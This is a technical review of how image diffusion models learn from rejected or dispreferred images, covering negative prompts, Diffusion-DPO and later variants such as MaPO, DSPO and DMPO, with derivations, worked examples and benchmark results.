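# Learning from negative feedback in image diffusion models

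## Diffusion models, guidance and the forms of negative feedback

An image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture step by step, usually following a written prompt. A user might ask for a portrait of a violinist and reject the result because the hand on the bow has six fingers. To make such errors less common for all users, the developer can fine-tune the model, which means giving the finished model a further, much shorter round of training, with the rejected pictures as examples of what to avoid.

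Hands are a fair test case because image models often get them wrong and people notice. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to mark the faults in generated images. Distorted, missing or duplicated body parts appeared at an average rate of 21.14 per cent, while the next most common fault, needless repetition of objects, appeared at 3.16 per cent. *3D Hand Mesh-Guided AI-Generated Malformed Hand Refinement with Hand Pose Transformation* (2025) still reported deformed hands as a frequent failure of Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open image models. Its method redraws the hand after the image is generated, whereas fine-tuning tries to keep the model from generating a malformed hand in the first place.

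Negative feedback can also be used for unlearning, which means fine-tuning a model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. A company may want its model to stop producing nudity or gore, for example, however well drawn. The developer again has a set of unwanted images and a loss that makes the model less likely to produce them. But unlearning succeeds when the model stops producing the unwanted content and its other outputs stay the same, not when general quality improves, as it does when a model learns to draw better hands.

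### How the model learns, and what stands in for likelihood

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image $x_0$, pick a random step $t$ between 1 and $T$ (they used 1,000 steps), and mix the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ slides from a clean picture to pure static. The network sees $x_t$, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt $c$. It has to predict the noise, and training minimises the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction:

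$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

This quantity is the denoising error. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image to save memory.

To discourage the six-fingered violinist, a developer would ideally lower the probability that the model assigns to that picture. This is easy with a language model, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. With a diffusion model, countless noisy paths lead to the same picture, and its exact probability is an integral over all of them, which nobody can compute. Ho and colleagues instead had an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of an image. The bound is mostly a sum of denoising errors at the different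 steps, each with its own weight, so a low denoising error guarantees a reasonably high likelihood.

Lowering the error on a good image raises a lower bound on its likelihood, but negative feedback has no matching guarantee. Raising the error on a bad image lowers the bound, which does not prove that the likelihood itself fell.

Ho and colleagues also deliberately left the weights in the bound out of the loss above. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training with the unweighted loss gave an FID of 3.17, against 13.51 with the full bound (FID compares generated with real images; lower is better). The full bound gave slightly better likelihood, at 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75, but they found that most of those bits described details too fine for anyone to see. Denoising error is therefore a workable stand-in for likelihood, which is itself only a loose guide to what people see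 in a picture.

The raw error also depends on the image. A clear sky is easier to denoise than lace, whatever anyone thinks of either. Preference methods therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, the reference model, and measure change against it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, write the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities at a given step as proportional, up to a constant, to

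$$-\tfrac12\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

The value is positive if the model denoises this image better than it did before fine-tuning, and negative if it does worse. Diffusion-DPO, the pairwise loss that much of the later work builds on, trains the model to widen the gap between this value for a preferred image and for a dispreferred one.

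### Guidance and negative prompts

Image models had a way of steering away from things before anyone trained them on rejected pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict noise both with and without its conditioning input, simply by blanking out that input at random during training. When sampling, they ran the network both ways at every step and combined the results. In the general form that text-to-image work now uses, the rule is

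$$\hat\epsilon = (\omega+1)\,\epsilon(\text{prompt}) - \omega\,\epsilon(\text{negative})$$

In the original version, the "negative" input is empty. The same formula can be written as $\epsilon(\text{prompt}) + \omega\,[\epsilon(\text{prompt}) - \epsilon(\text{negative})]$, which starts at the prompted prediction and moves further away from the contrasting prediction, the negative branch. A larger $\omega$ makes each image better but the set of images less varied. The method spread fast, and *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among its adopters.

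Guidance scales are not always directly comparable across papers, because two conventions are in use. *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple* (Tee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) writes guidance as $\epsilon(\text{empty}) + \omega\,[\epsilon(\text{prompt}) - \epsilon(\text{empty})]$, where $\omega = 1$ means no guidance. In Ho and Salimans's version, $\omega = 0$ means no guidance. Both describe the same family of samplers, but the scales differ by one, so 8 in Ho and Salimans's notation is 9 in the other. Among recent papers, *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) uses the former and *VSF* (2025) the latter.

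A negative prompt replaces the empty input with text. The user types "deformed hands, extra fingers" into a separate box, the negative branch predicts noise for that text, and the subtraction moves the picture away from it. *VSF* credits the discovery to the user community. The network still makes two passes and its weights do not change, so the negative prompt affects only the current picture. The next user has to type the words again, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out.

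A negative prompt also acts less directly than it appears to. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked the network's attention through 30 sampling steps of Stable Diffusion 2. In a portrait of a woman, attention for the word "glasses" settled on her head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but took until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The two branches process the same noisy image separately and interact only through the subtraction, so the negative branch cannot locate the glasses until a face has formed. Over ten prompt pairs and ten random seeds, the influence of negative nouns peaked around step 5, and that of adjectives levelled off around step 10. Applying "glasses" as a negative prompt during the first three steps alone produced glasses in a portrait that would otherwise have had none.

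This kind of guidance fails on models that generate the whole image in a single step, where *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024) found that it leaves the output full of artefacts. Newer rules also change what the sampler subtracts. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) describes a rule that subtracts $\lambda\,[\epsilon(\text{negative}) - \epsilon(\text{empty})]$ from the prompted prediction, so that the unwanted direction starts from the unprompted prediction and has its own strength, $\lambda$. All of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas Diffusion-NPO trains a second model on reversed preferences and uses it as the negative branch.

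### Four forms of negative feedback

The violinist's rejection can reach the developer in several shapes, and they carry different information.

If the user saw two pictures of a violinist and picked the other one, the six-fingered picture is the loser of a comparison. Papers call the two images the winner and loser, or the preferred and dispreferred image. The developer learns which picture one person preferred for one prompt. Unless the user declares a tie, there is a winner and a loser even when both pictures are excellent or both show six fingers.

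People often disagree about which image is better. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, a public collection of users' choices between images, asked human experts to predict those choices. The experts scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 for random answers. Some of the disagreement arose because the experts could not know what picture the user had in mind. To account for differences between people, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. A method that pools everyone's rejected images into a single notion of "bad" averages over their different tastes.

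A thumbs-down is an absolute judgment that one image falls below a user's standard, so it needs no second image for comparison. It does not show what a better image would have looked like, and the standard differs from user to user. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) argues that such signals are plentiful on the web while ranked pairs are expensive. That seems right, but the paper's own experiment derived its labels from the Pick-a-Pic comparisons instead of using real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An image counted as desirable if anyone had preferred it at least once and as undesirable otherwise, which gave 237,530 desirable images and 690,538 undesirable ones. Roughly three quarters of the training set therefore carried a thumbs-down that nobody had given, and each of these labels has the same weakness as the comparison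 it came from.

A low score also records how bad an image is. The score may come from a person, as when Xu and colleagues' annotators rated images on seven-point scales for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity. It may also come from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score an image for a prompt, which can score as many images as the developer generates. But a single score combines different kinds of fault, so six fingers, a missing violin and dull lighting can all produce the same low number, and somebody has to decide how much each fault counts. Xu and colleagues told their annotators that for most tasks fidelity and harmlessness outweigh a close match to the prompt, and they trained their reward model on the resulting rankings.

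A developer who wants better hands can use a scorer trained to judge them. *InfinityHuman* (2025), which describes a video system, fine-tuned an existing scorer on 10,000 pairs of hand images so that a low score reflects the quality of the hand. Any scorer is still a proxy, however, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that training against a reward model can exploit its flaws. In this case, the score could rise without the hands improving.

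The bluntest signal is that an image belongs to a forbidden category. A classifier or a written policy might mark it as nudity, for example, but this label doesn't indicate the image's quality or which part of it is to blame. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) give the example of a nude woman in a forest. A model trained only to move away from this image can lose the ability to generate women and forests along with nudity. They instead use pairs of images that are alike except that one contains the unwanted feature, so that what the images share cancels out in the loss.

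The rejection of the violinist picture is ambiguous in the same way. The picture contains a bow, a face and a concert hall as well as a bad hand, and no label of any of these forms is enough on its own to identify the fingers as the problem.

### Test models, LoRA and the measures

Most of the evidence in this field comes from two models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022, 0.9 billion parameters) and Stable Diffusion XL, or SDXL (2023, about 3 billion). Some recent work adds a stronger model, as *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) does with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Results on the two older models are good for comparing methods but are weaker evidence of how the same training would affect a current commercial system.

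Many experiments do not update the whole network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a LoRA of rank 32 (the rank that Park and colleagues use) trains 65,536 numbers instead of 1,048,576. Switching off the addition restores the original model, so the reference model takes almost no extra memory. *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (2025) cites an earlier project, Concept Sliders, that improved hands with parameter-efficient training on a curated set of images.

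Several of the usual measures build on CLIP, a network trained to place images near matching captions. One of these, HPSv2, comes from *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). The baseline values in the table come from *Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) and were measured on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Measure | What it computes | Better | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Fit of image to prompt, by a CLIP model fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic choices | Higher | 20.75 | 22.06 |
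| HPSv2 | The same kind of score, from CLIP fine-tuned on 798,090 human choices | Higher | 26.84 | 27.89 |
| ImageReward | Output of a reward model trained on about 137,000 expert comparisons | Higher | 0.106 | 0.625 |
| Aesthetic score | Predicted visual appeal, from a CLIP-based network that ignores the prompt | Higher | 5.54 | 6.11 |
| CLIP score | Similarity of image and prompt according to ordinary CLIP | Higher | | |
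| FID | Distance between the feature statistics of generated and real image sets | Lower | | |
| LPIPS | Perceptual distance between two images, from a network's internal features | Lower means more alike | | |
| Defence success rate | Share of outputs that stay acceptable when someone tries to elicit forbidden content | Higher | | |

The baselines help in reading small numbers. Moving from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a model more than three times its size is worth 1.31 points of PickScore, so a fine-tuning method that gains half a point on the same prompts has done a good deal. (Some papers divide PickScore and HPSv2 by 100.)

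FID is a questionable measure of what people like. Kirstain and colleagues had people judge images from nine models on 100 captions, and the FID ranking of the models had a correlation of −0.900 with the human ranking, compared with 0.917 for PickScore. Xu and colleagues compared six models and found correlations with human preferences of 0.09 for FID and 0.60 for CLIP score. FID is still useful in unlearning, for checking whether a model's ordinary output has drifted. LPIPS is also used for this. Park and colleagues compare images from the original and unlearned models and report 1 − LPIPS, so a higher value means that unlearning changed the images less.

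PickScore has the opposite weakness. It was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, as were many of the fine-tuned models it scores. A rise in PickScore after such training partly counts the same users' preferences twice, so a direct vote by people who did not contribute to the training data is stronger evidence.

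## What the dispreferred image does in a pairwise loss

Suppose a user saw two pictures of the violinist and chose the one with five fingers on the bow hand over the one with six. A developer could train on the chosen picture alone, but Diffusion-DPO uses both. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, adapting direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had devised for language models. The final loss is short, but it rests on several approximations that limit what a model can learn from the six-fingered picture.

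### From a choice to a loss

The derivation starts with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for choices between two things. It supposes that each image $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,c)$ for the prompt $c$, and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

$$p(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

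Here $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser. If the scores are equal, each image has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to 88 per cent. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these chances, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both images are good or both are bad. The formula also assumes that an image has the same score for all users, and it does not allow for ties. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* dropped about 12 per cent of the pairs in the second version of Pick-a-Pic before training because they were ties.

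If the developer knew the scores, the next step would be to make high-scoring images more likely without letting the model drift too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two probability distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. Without this penalty, the optimal model would always produce the single highest-scoring image.

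This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model, $p^*$, has the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the score and divided by the normalizer $Z(c)$ so that they add up to one. We can check this solution by substituting it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(c) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*)$. The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and the second is largest when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

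Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, because it sums over every possible image. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the score:

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so the $\beta\log Z(c)$ terms cancel. DPO then puts the trainable model $p_\theta$ in the place of $p^*$ and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

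$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(x^w) - \rho(x^l)]\big), \qquad \rho(x) = \log p_\theta(x \mid c) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)$$

Here $\rho$ is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for an image. The developer no longer needs a separate reward model. The algebra so far is exact if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network is flexible enough to represent $p^*$.

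### From likelihoods to denoising errors

The DPO loss still contains the probability of the finished image, which nobody can compute for a diffusion model, so Wallace and colleagues replaced that probability in four steps.

1. They scored whole paths instead of finished pictures. As *InPO* (2025) recounts, they spread an image's reward over all the diffusion paths that could have led to it and applied the KL penalty to the paths. The penalty on paths is an upper bound on the penalty on pictures. It also charges the model for taking a new route to the same picture.

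2. They moved an average outside the loss. A path's log-ratio is the sum of its steps' log-ratios, so the loss now contains $-\log\sigma$ of an average over paths and steps. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and by Jensen's inequality the average of the per-step losses is at least as large as the loss of the average. Training minimises this larger quantity, for which one random step per pair is enough.

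3. They swapped the source of the noisy images. Strictly, the paths should come from the model itself, traced back from the picture to the noise that the model would have turned into it. Such paths are impractical to sample, so the method adds noise to the picture in the ordinary way. This move is an approximation with no guarantee attached. It holds up as long as the model's denoising really does reverse the noising, which may become less true of the dispreferred picture as training goes on.

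4. They turned the log-ratios into denoising errors. Each step is a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, so a log-ratio reduces to a difference between squared errors, times a weight that depends on the step $t$. In practice the weight becomes a constant, as in the simplified loss of Ho and colleagues.

The result compares how much the denoising error has changed on each image since fine-tuning began:

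$$\Delta = \lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(-B\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

$B$ collects $\beta$, the number of steps and the remaining constants. A negative $\Delta$ means the model denoises the image better than the reference model does. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the difference between the two $\Delta$s as how much more the model improves on the reference for the preferred image than for the dispreferred one. Tee and colleagues omit the minus sign in front of $B$ in their background formula, which, with their definition of $\Delta$, would train the model towards the dispreferred image.

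For each training pair, the program picks a random step $t$, adds noise to both pictures, and runs the current model and the reference model on each, giving four predictions and four errors. Fu and colleagues use the same noise for both pictures, which should make the errors for the two pictures easier to compare.

The loss also assumes that a user's preference between two finished pictures holds at every level of noise, though no symbol in the formula represents this assumption. At a very noisy step, the violinist's hand is still a blur with no fingers to count, but training pushes the model away from the six-fingered picture there too. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) treats this fixed preference as the core assumption of Diffusion-DPO and describes later methods that relax it by judging steps separately.

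### The gradient

Let $e_w$ and $e_l$ be the current model's denoising errors on the preferred and dispreferred images. The reference model is frozen, so only these two errors change during training, and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = B\,s\,\big(\nabla e_w - \nabla e_l\big), \qquad s = \sigma\big(B(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the $e_w$ term pushes the preferred image's error down and the $e_l$ term pushes the dispreferred image's error up. Both terms have the same weight, $s$, which starts at 0.5. It shrinks towards zero as the pair becomes well separated and grows towards one if the model's ordering is badly wrong. As Fu and colleagues point out, this weight changes the size of the update but not its direction.

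For each image, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the network's prediction is $2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)$. On the preferred image, the update moves the prediction towards a definite target, the true noise. The update on the dispreferred image moves the prediction further from the true noise, in the direction of its existing error. This makes the network worse at recovering the six-fingered picture, but the dispreferred term contains no information about what a good hand would look like, so that information has to come from the preferred picture or from the original training.

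The push to raise the dispreferred image's error also has no natural stopping point, because that error has no upper limit, whereas the preferred image's error can't fall below zero. The derivative grows with the error, and only the shrinking weight $s$ slows the push. Because both images share the same model weights, the preferred image's error can rise even as the gap widens (likelihood displacement). Sharing weights also has a benefit, because the pull and the push partly cancel on whatever the two images have in common, as in Park and colleagues' matched pairs.

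### A worked example

This example uses $B = 1000$. Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so both $\Delta$s are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training then lowers the preferred image's error and raises the dispreferred image's error by 0.001 each, $\Delta_w - \Delta_l = -0.002$, the sigmoid's input is $+2$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(2) = 0.127$. The weight $s$ on this pair's gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.119, less than a quarter of its original value. The table shows some other outcomes.

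| Change in preferred error | Change in dispreferred error | Loss | Weight $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −0.001 | +0.001 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| −0.002 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | +0.002 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| +0.004 | +0.006 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| +0.001 | −0.001 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

A large $B$ mostly makes training on a pair stop early. The loss falls to 0.127 at a gap of 0.002 when $B = 1000$, but only at a gap of 0.02 when $B = 100$. This matches the role of $\beta$ in the original objective, where a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference.

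Four rows of the table have the same loss because it depends only on the gap, but they describe very different models. In one row, the model has improved on the preferred picture and is unchanged on the dispreferred one. In another, it is unchanged on the preferred picture and has become worse at the dispreferred one. In the row with +0.004 and +0.006, it has become worse at both.

Tee and colleagues write that pairwise methods typically handle negative feedback "only implicitly". The loss specifies which of two images is preferred, but not how good or bad either one is. Training on two images of violinists with six-fingered hands therefore still pulls the model towards one of them, and training on two excellent images still pushes it away from one. The loss also treats a slightly flawed image and a complete failure the same if each lost one comparison. The word "implicitly" can mislead,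 though, because the dispreferred image supplies one of the gradient's two terms, with the same weight as the preferred image's.

### First results, and what has been found since

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts once ties are removed. Its images came from a beta version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) report in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* that the original set-up used $\beta = 2500$ and batches of 2,048 pairs.

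Later teams have evaluated the models that Wallace and colleagues released. The most useful comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, here ordinary training on the preferred images alone, because it shows what the dispreferred images add. The scores below come from *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* and use Pick-a-Pic prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100.

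| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Preferred images only | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 20.66 | 21.24 | 21.06 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReward | −0.148 | 0.495 | 0.075 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 22.03 | 22.24 | 22.56 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | 0.511 | 0.583 | 0.758 |

Discarding the dispreferred images worked better than using them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but worse on SDXL. The same pattern appears on two other sets of prompts.

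A likely reason is that many of the losing images in Pick-a-Pic are probably better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates, so pushing the model away from them wastes good examples. SDXL already generates images about as well as the models that made the winning images, so it has little to gain from copying those images and more from learning how the two images in each pair differ.

Hong and colleagues found a larger difference on SDXL. Training on the preferred images alone lowered PickScore from 22.4 to 22.0, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 22.7. They add that Wallace and colleagues also saw supervised fine-tuning damage a strong model. The two teams disagree about whether training on the preferred images alone helps or harms SDXL, but both found that Diffusion-DPO did better. Diffusion-DPO also raised PickScore from 22.23 to 22.81 on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but that comparison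 did not include supervised fine-tuning.

Diffusion-DPO raises SDXL's PickScore, but human votes show no sign of an improvement. Imgsys is a public site where anonymous users choose between images from different models. When Hong and colleagues recorded its ranking of 25 models on 3 June 2024, plain SDXL was 18th and the Diffusion-DPO version was 20th. That two-place difference may be noise. The votes are a more independent test than PickScore, because PickScore and Diffusion-DPO both learned from Pick-a-Pic choices.

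### MaPO: dropping the reference model

Diffusion-DPO compares the model's error on each image with the reference model's error, so the loss can be low even when the model still denoises the dispreferred image better. Suppose a developer wants cartoons, and the reference model's error is 0.150 on the preferred cartoon and 0.100 on the dispreferred photograph. After some training, the errors are 0.149 and 0.101. With $B = 1000$, the loss has fallen to 0.127 and the pair has lost most of its influence on training, but the model still denoises the photograph far better than the cartoon. Hong and colleagues call this problem reference mismatch.

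Their method, margin-aware preference optimization or MaPO, removes the reference model and compares the two errors directly. In its first version the loss is

$$L_{\text{MaPO}} = e_w - \beta\,\log\sigma\big(T\,[\phi(e_w) - \phi(e_l)]\big), \qquad \phi(e) = \frac{e}{\exp(e) - 1}$$

The first term is ordinary training on the preferred image, which gives that image an absolute target as well as a relative one. The second is a pairwise term that still pushes up the dispreferred image's error. The function $\phi$ falls from 1 at zero error towards 0 as the error grows, so raising the dispreferred image's error lowers the loss by less and less, and never by more than a fixed amount in total.

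For errors well below one, however, $\phi$ is almost a straight line. Its slope is −0.50 at zero and still −0.48 at an error of 0.1. In that range the pairwise term weights the two images almost equally, so most of the extra pull towards the preferred image must come from the first term. The bound mainly protects against a runaway.

One test of MaPO used 1,000 pairs of SDXL images, with the preferred image generated from a prompt for a Disney-style animation and the dispreferred one from a prompt for a realistic picture. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose MaPO's results over those of Diffusion-DPO and supervised fine-tuning in at least 73 per cent of cases, and in nearly all cases when the target style was pixel art. Lowering Diffusion-DPO's $\beta$ from 2500 to as little as 50 did not produce the cartoon style. The judge's instructions emphasised cartoon or pixel-art features,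 so this experiment measures how well a method adopts a new style more than how good its pictures are.

*Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the published version, raises $\phi$ to an adjustable power and extends the tests to five tasks. They found that MaPO's advantage grew with the distance between the reference model and the training images. Where that distance is small, as with general preferences on Pick-a-Pic, the evidence is mixed. In the 2024 experiments, MaPO had a lower PickScore than Diffusion-DPO (22.5 against 22.7) but a higher aesthetic score (6.17 against 6.03), and it ranked 7th on Imgsys. It also took 14.5 per cent less training time because it had no second model to run.

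### DSPO: working on scores

Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025) argue in *DSPO* that Diffusion-DPO can lead to worse results because its chain of approximations means it minimises only an estimate of the DPO loss. Their method, direct score preference optimization (DSPO), returns to the kind of objective used to train diffusion models originally.

In this setting a "score" is not a mark out of ten. It is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the noisy image, and it points in the direction in which the image becomes more probable. A noise prediction is the same thing up to a negative factor. DSPO builds a target score from two parts: the score of the training data, and a correction that makes the preferred image more likely to win its comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model the correction is

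$$\nabla_{x_t^w}\log\sigma\big(r(x_t^w) - r(x_t^l)\big) = \big[1 - \sigma\big(r(x_t^w) - r(x_t^l)\big)\big]\,\nabla_{x_t^w}\, r(x_t^w)$$

The reward $r$ is DPO's log-ratio between the model and the reference. The derivative is with respect to the preferred image, so the dispreferred image appears only in the weight in square brackets, which controls how strongly the target for the preferred image shifts. The target has no separate term that raises the dispreferred image's error. The dispreferred image therefore has a less direct role in DSPO than in the other two variants here.

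Measurements of DSPO on SDXL vary a good deal between teams. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* reports that DSPO, retrained from the released code, produced images with a higher PickScore than plain SDXL's on 56.3 per cent of Pick-a-Pic prompts, against 74.5 per cent for Diffusion-DPO. The paper also reports the same average PickScore for both methods, 22.56, which is hard to square with such different win rates. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a win rate of 70.0 per cent for DSPO. These figures don't settle whether avoiding the estimate in Diffusion-DPO produces better images.

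*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes a newer method that can work without rejected images. It supplies a winning and a losing prediction at every denoising step. These can come from two models trained on preference data, or from one reference model run once with the original prompt and once with a deliberately degraded version of it.

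### DMPO: changing the divergence

Divergence minimization preference optimization (DMPO) keeps both images and the reference model but changes the loss. It builds on the result that, with many samples per prompt, the gradient of Diffusion-DPO is the gradient of a forward KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for missing anything the ideal model would produce, so the model spreads out to cover everything. DMPO instead minimises reverse KL, which penalises the model for producing images the ideal model would not, and so favours concentrating on the most preferred kind of image.

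The DMPO paper illustrates this with points on a plane. The desirable points formed two clusters in a ratio of 6 to 4, and the undesirable ones formed a third cluster off to the side. Diffusion-DPO moved its samples away from the undesirable cluster but scattered them fairly evenly, while DMPO gathered them around the larger desirable cluster.

Writing $u = -B(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ for the same gap as before, the DMPO loss is

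$$L_{\text{DMPO}} = \sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{1-\alpha} + \sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{\alpha}$$

The small constant $\alpha$ gives the loss a finite optimum at $u^* = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value used for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, $u^*$ is about 4.6, which in the worked example is a gap of 0.0046 between the two changes in error. Beyond this point, Diffusion-DPO would keep widening the gap, though more and more weakly, whereas DMPO reverses direction and pushes the dispreferred image's error back down. DMPO therefore limits the gap but still doesn't set an absolute level for either image's error.

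That limit comes from $\alpha$ rather than the choice of divergence, because an ordinary DPO loss that allows for a share $\alpha$ of wrong labels has the same optimum. Reverse KL instead changes the weight on each pair. The derivative of the DMPO loss with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,(u - u^*)$. Its magnitude is 1.15 at the start of training, compared with 0.5 for Diffusion-DPO. For a pair that the model has badly out of order, at $u = -4$, it is only 0.15, compared with 0.98. Diffusion-DPO therefore gives such pairs the most weight, while DMPO gives them very little. DMPO's low weight could help when the pair is mislabeled, but it could hurt when the label is right and the model needs correcting.

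DMPO's gains are clearest on the weakest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it reached a PickScore of 21.65 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, against 21.06 for Diffusion-DPO and 21.24 for supervised fine-tuning. Its lead over Diffusion-DPO was smaller with SDXL (22.64 against 22.56) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (22.94 against 22.81). In direct comparisons of the two methods on SDXL, DMPO had the higher PickScore on 51.5 per cent of prompts and the higher aesthetic score on 45.4 per cent. Human judges preferred DMPO to every alternative in a study with about 1,500 judgments, but all the images in that study came from versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

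## When pushing away from bad images harms good ones

The Diffusion-DPO loss can fall even when the model gets worse at denoising both images. Suppose that, for the violinist pair with $B = 1000$, training raises the error on the five-fingered picture by 0.001 and the error on the six-fingered one by 0.005. Then $\Delta_w - \Delta_l = -0.004$, the sigmoid's input is 4, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.018. The pair now has almost no influence on further training, even though the model has become worse at denoising the picture the user chose.

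Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They defined it for language models as a case where training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. In an image model, the visible but indirect sign is a rise in the average denoising error on the preferred images.

When training makes preferred responses less likely, other responses become more likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are just as good, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse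 unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. A picture has no exact opposite, but when both violinists become less likely, pictures that resemble neither and that nobody would choose can become more likely.

### Shared weights and similar images

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two denoising errors with respect to the model's weights, which both images share. One small training step moves the weights by $-\eta(g_w - g_l)$, where $\eta$ combines the step size with the pair's current weight. To a first approximation,

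$$\text{change in preferred error} \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The term $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is the improvement from training on the preferred image, and $g_w\cdot g_l$ is the side effect of pushing away from the dispreferred one. If the gradients are perpendicular, the side effect is zero. If they point in similar directions, as they may for two pictures of the same violinist, making the dispreferred picture harder to denoise also makes the preferred one harder to denoise.

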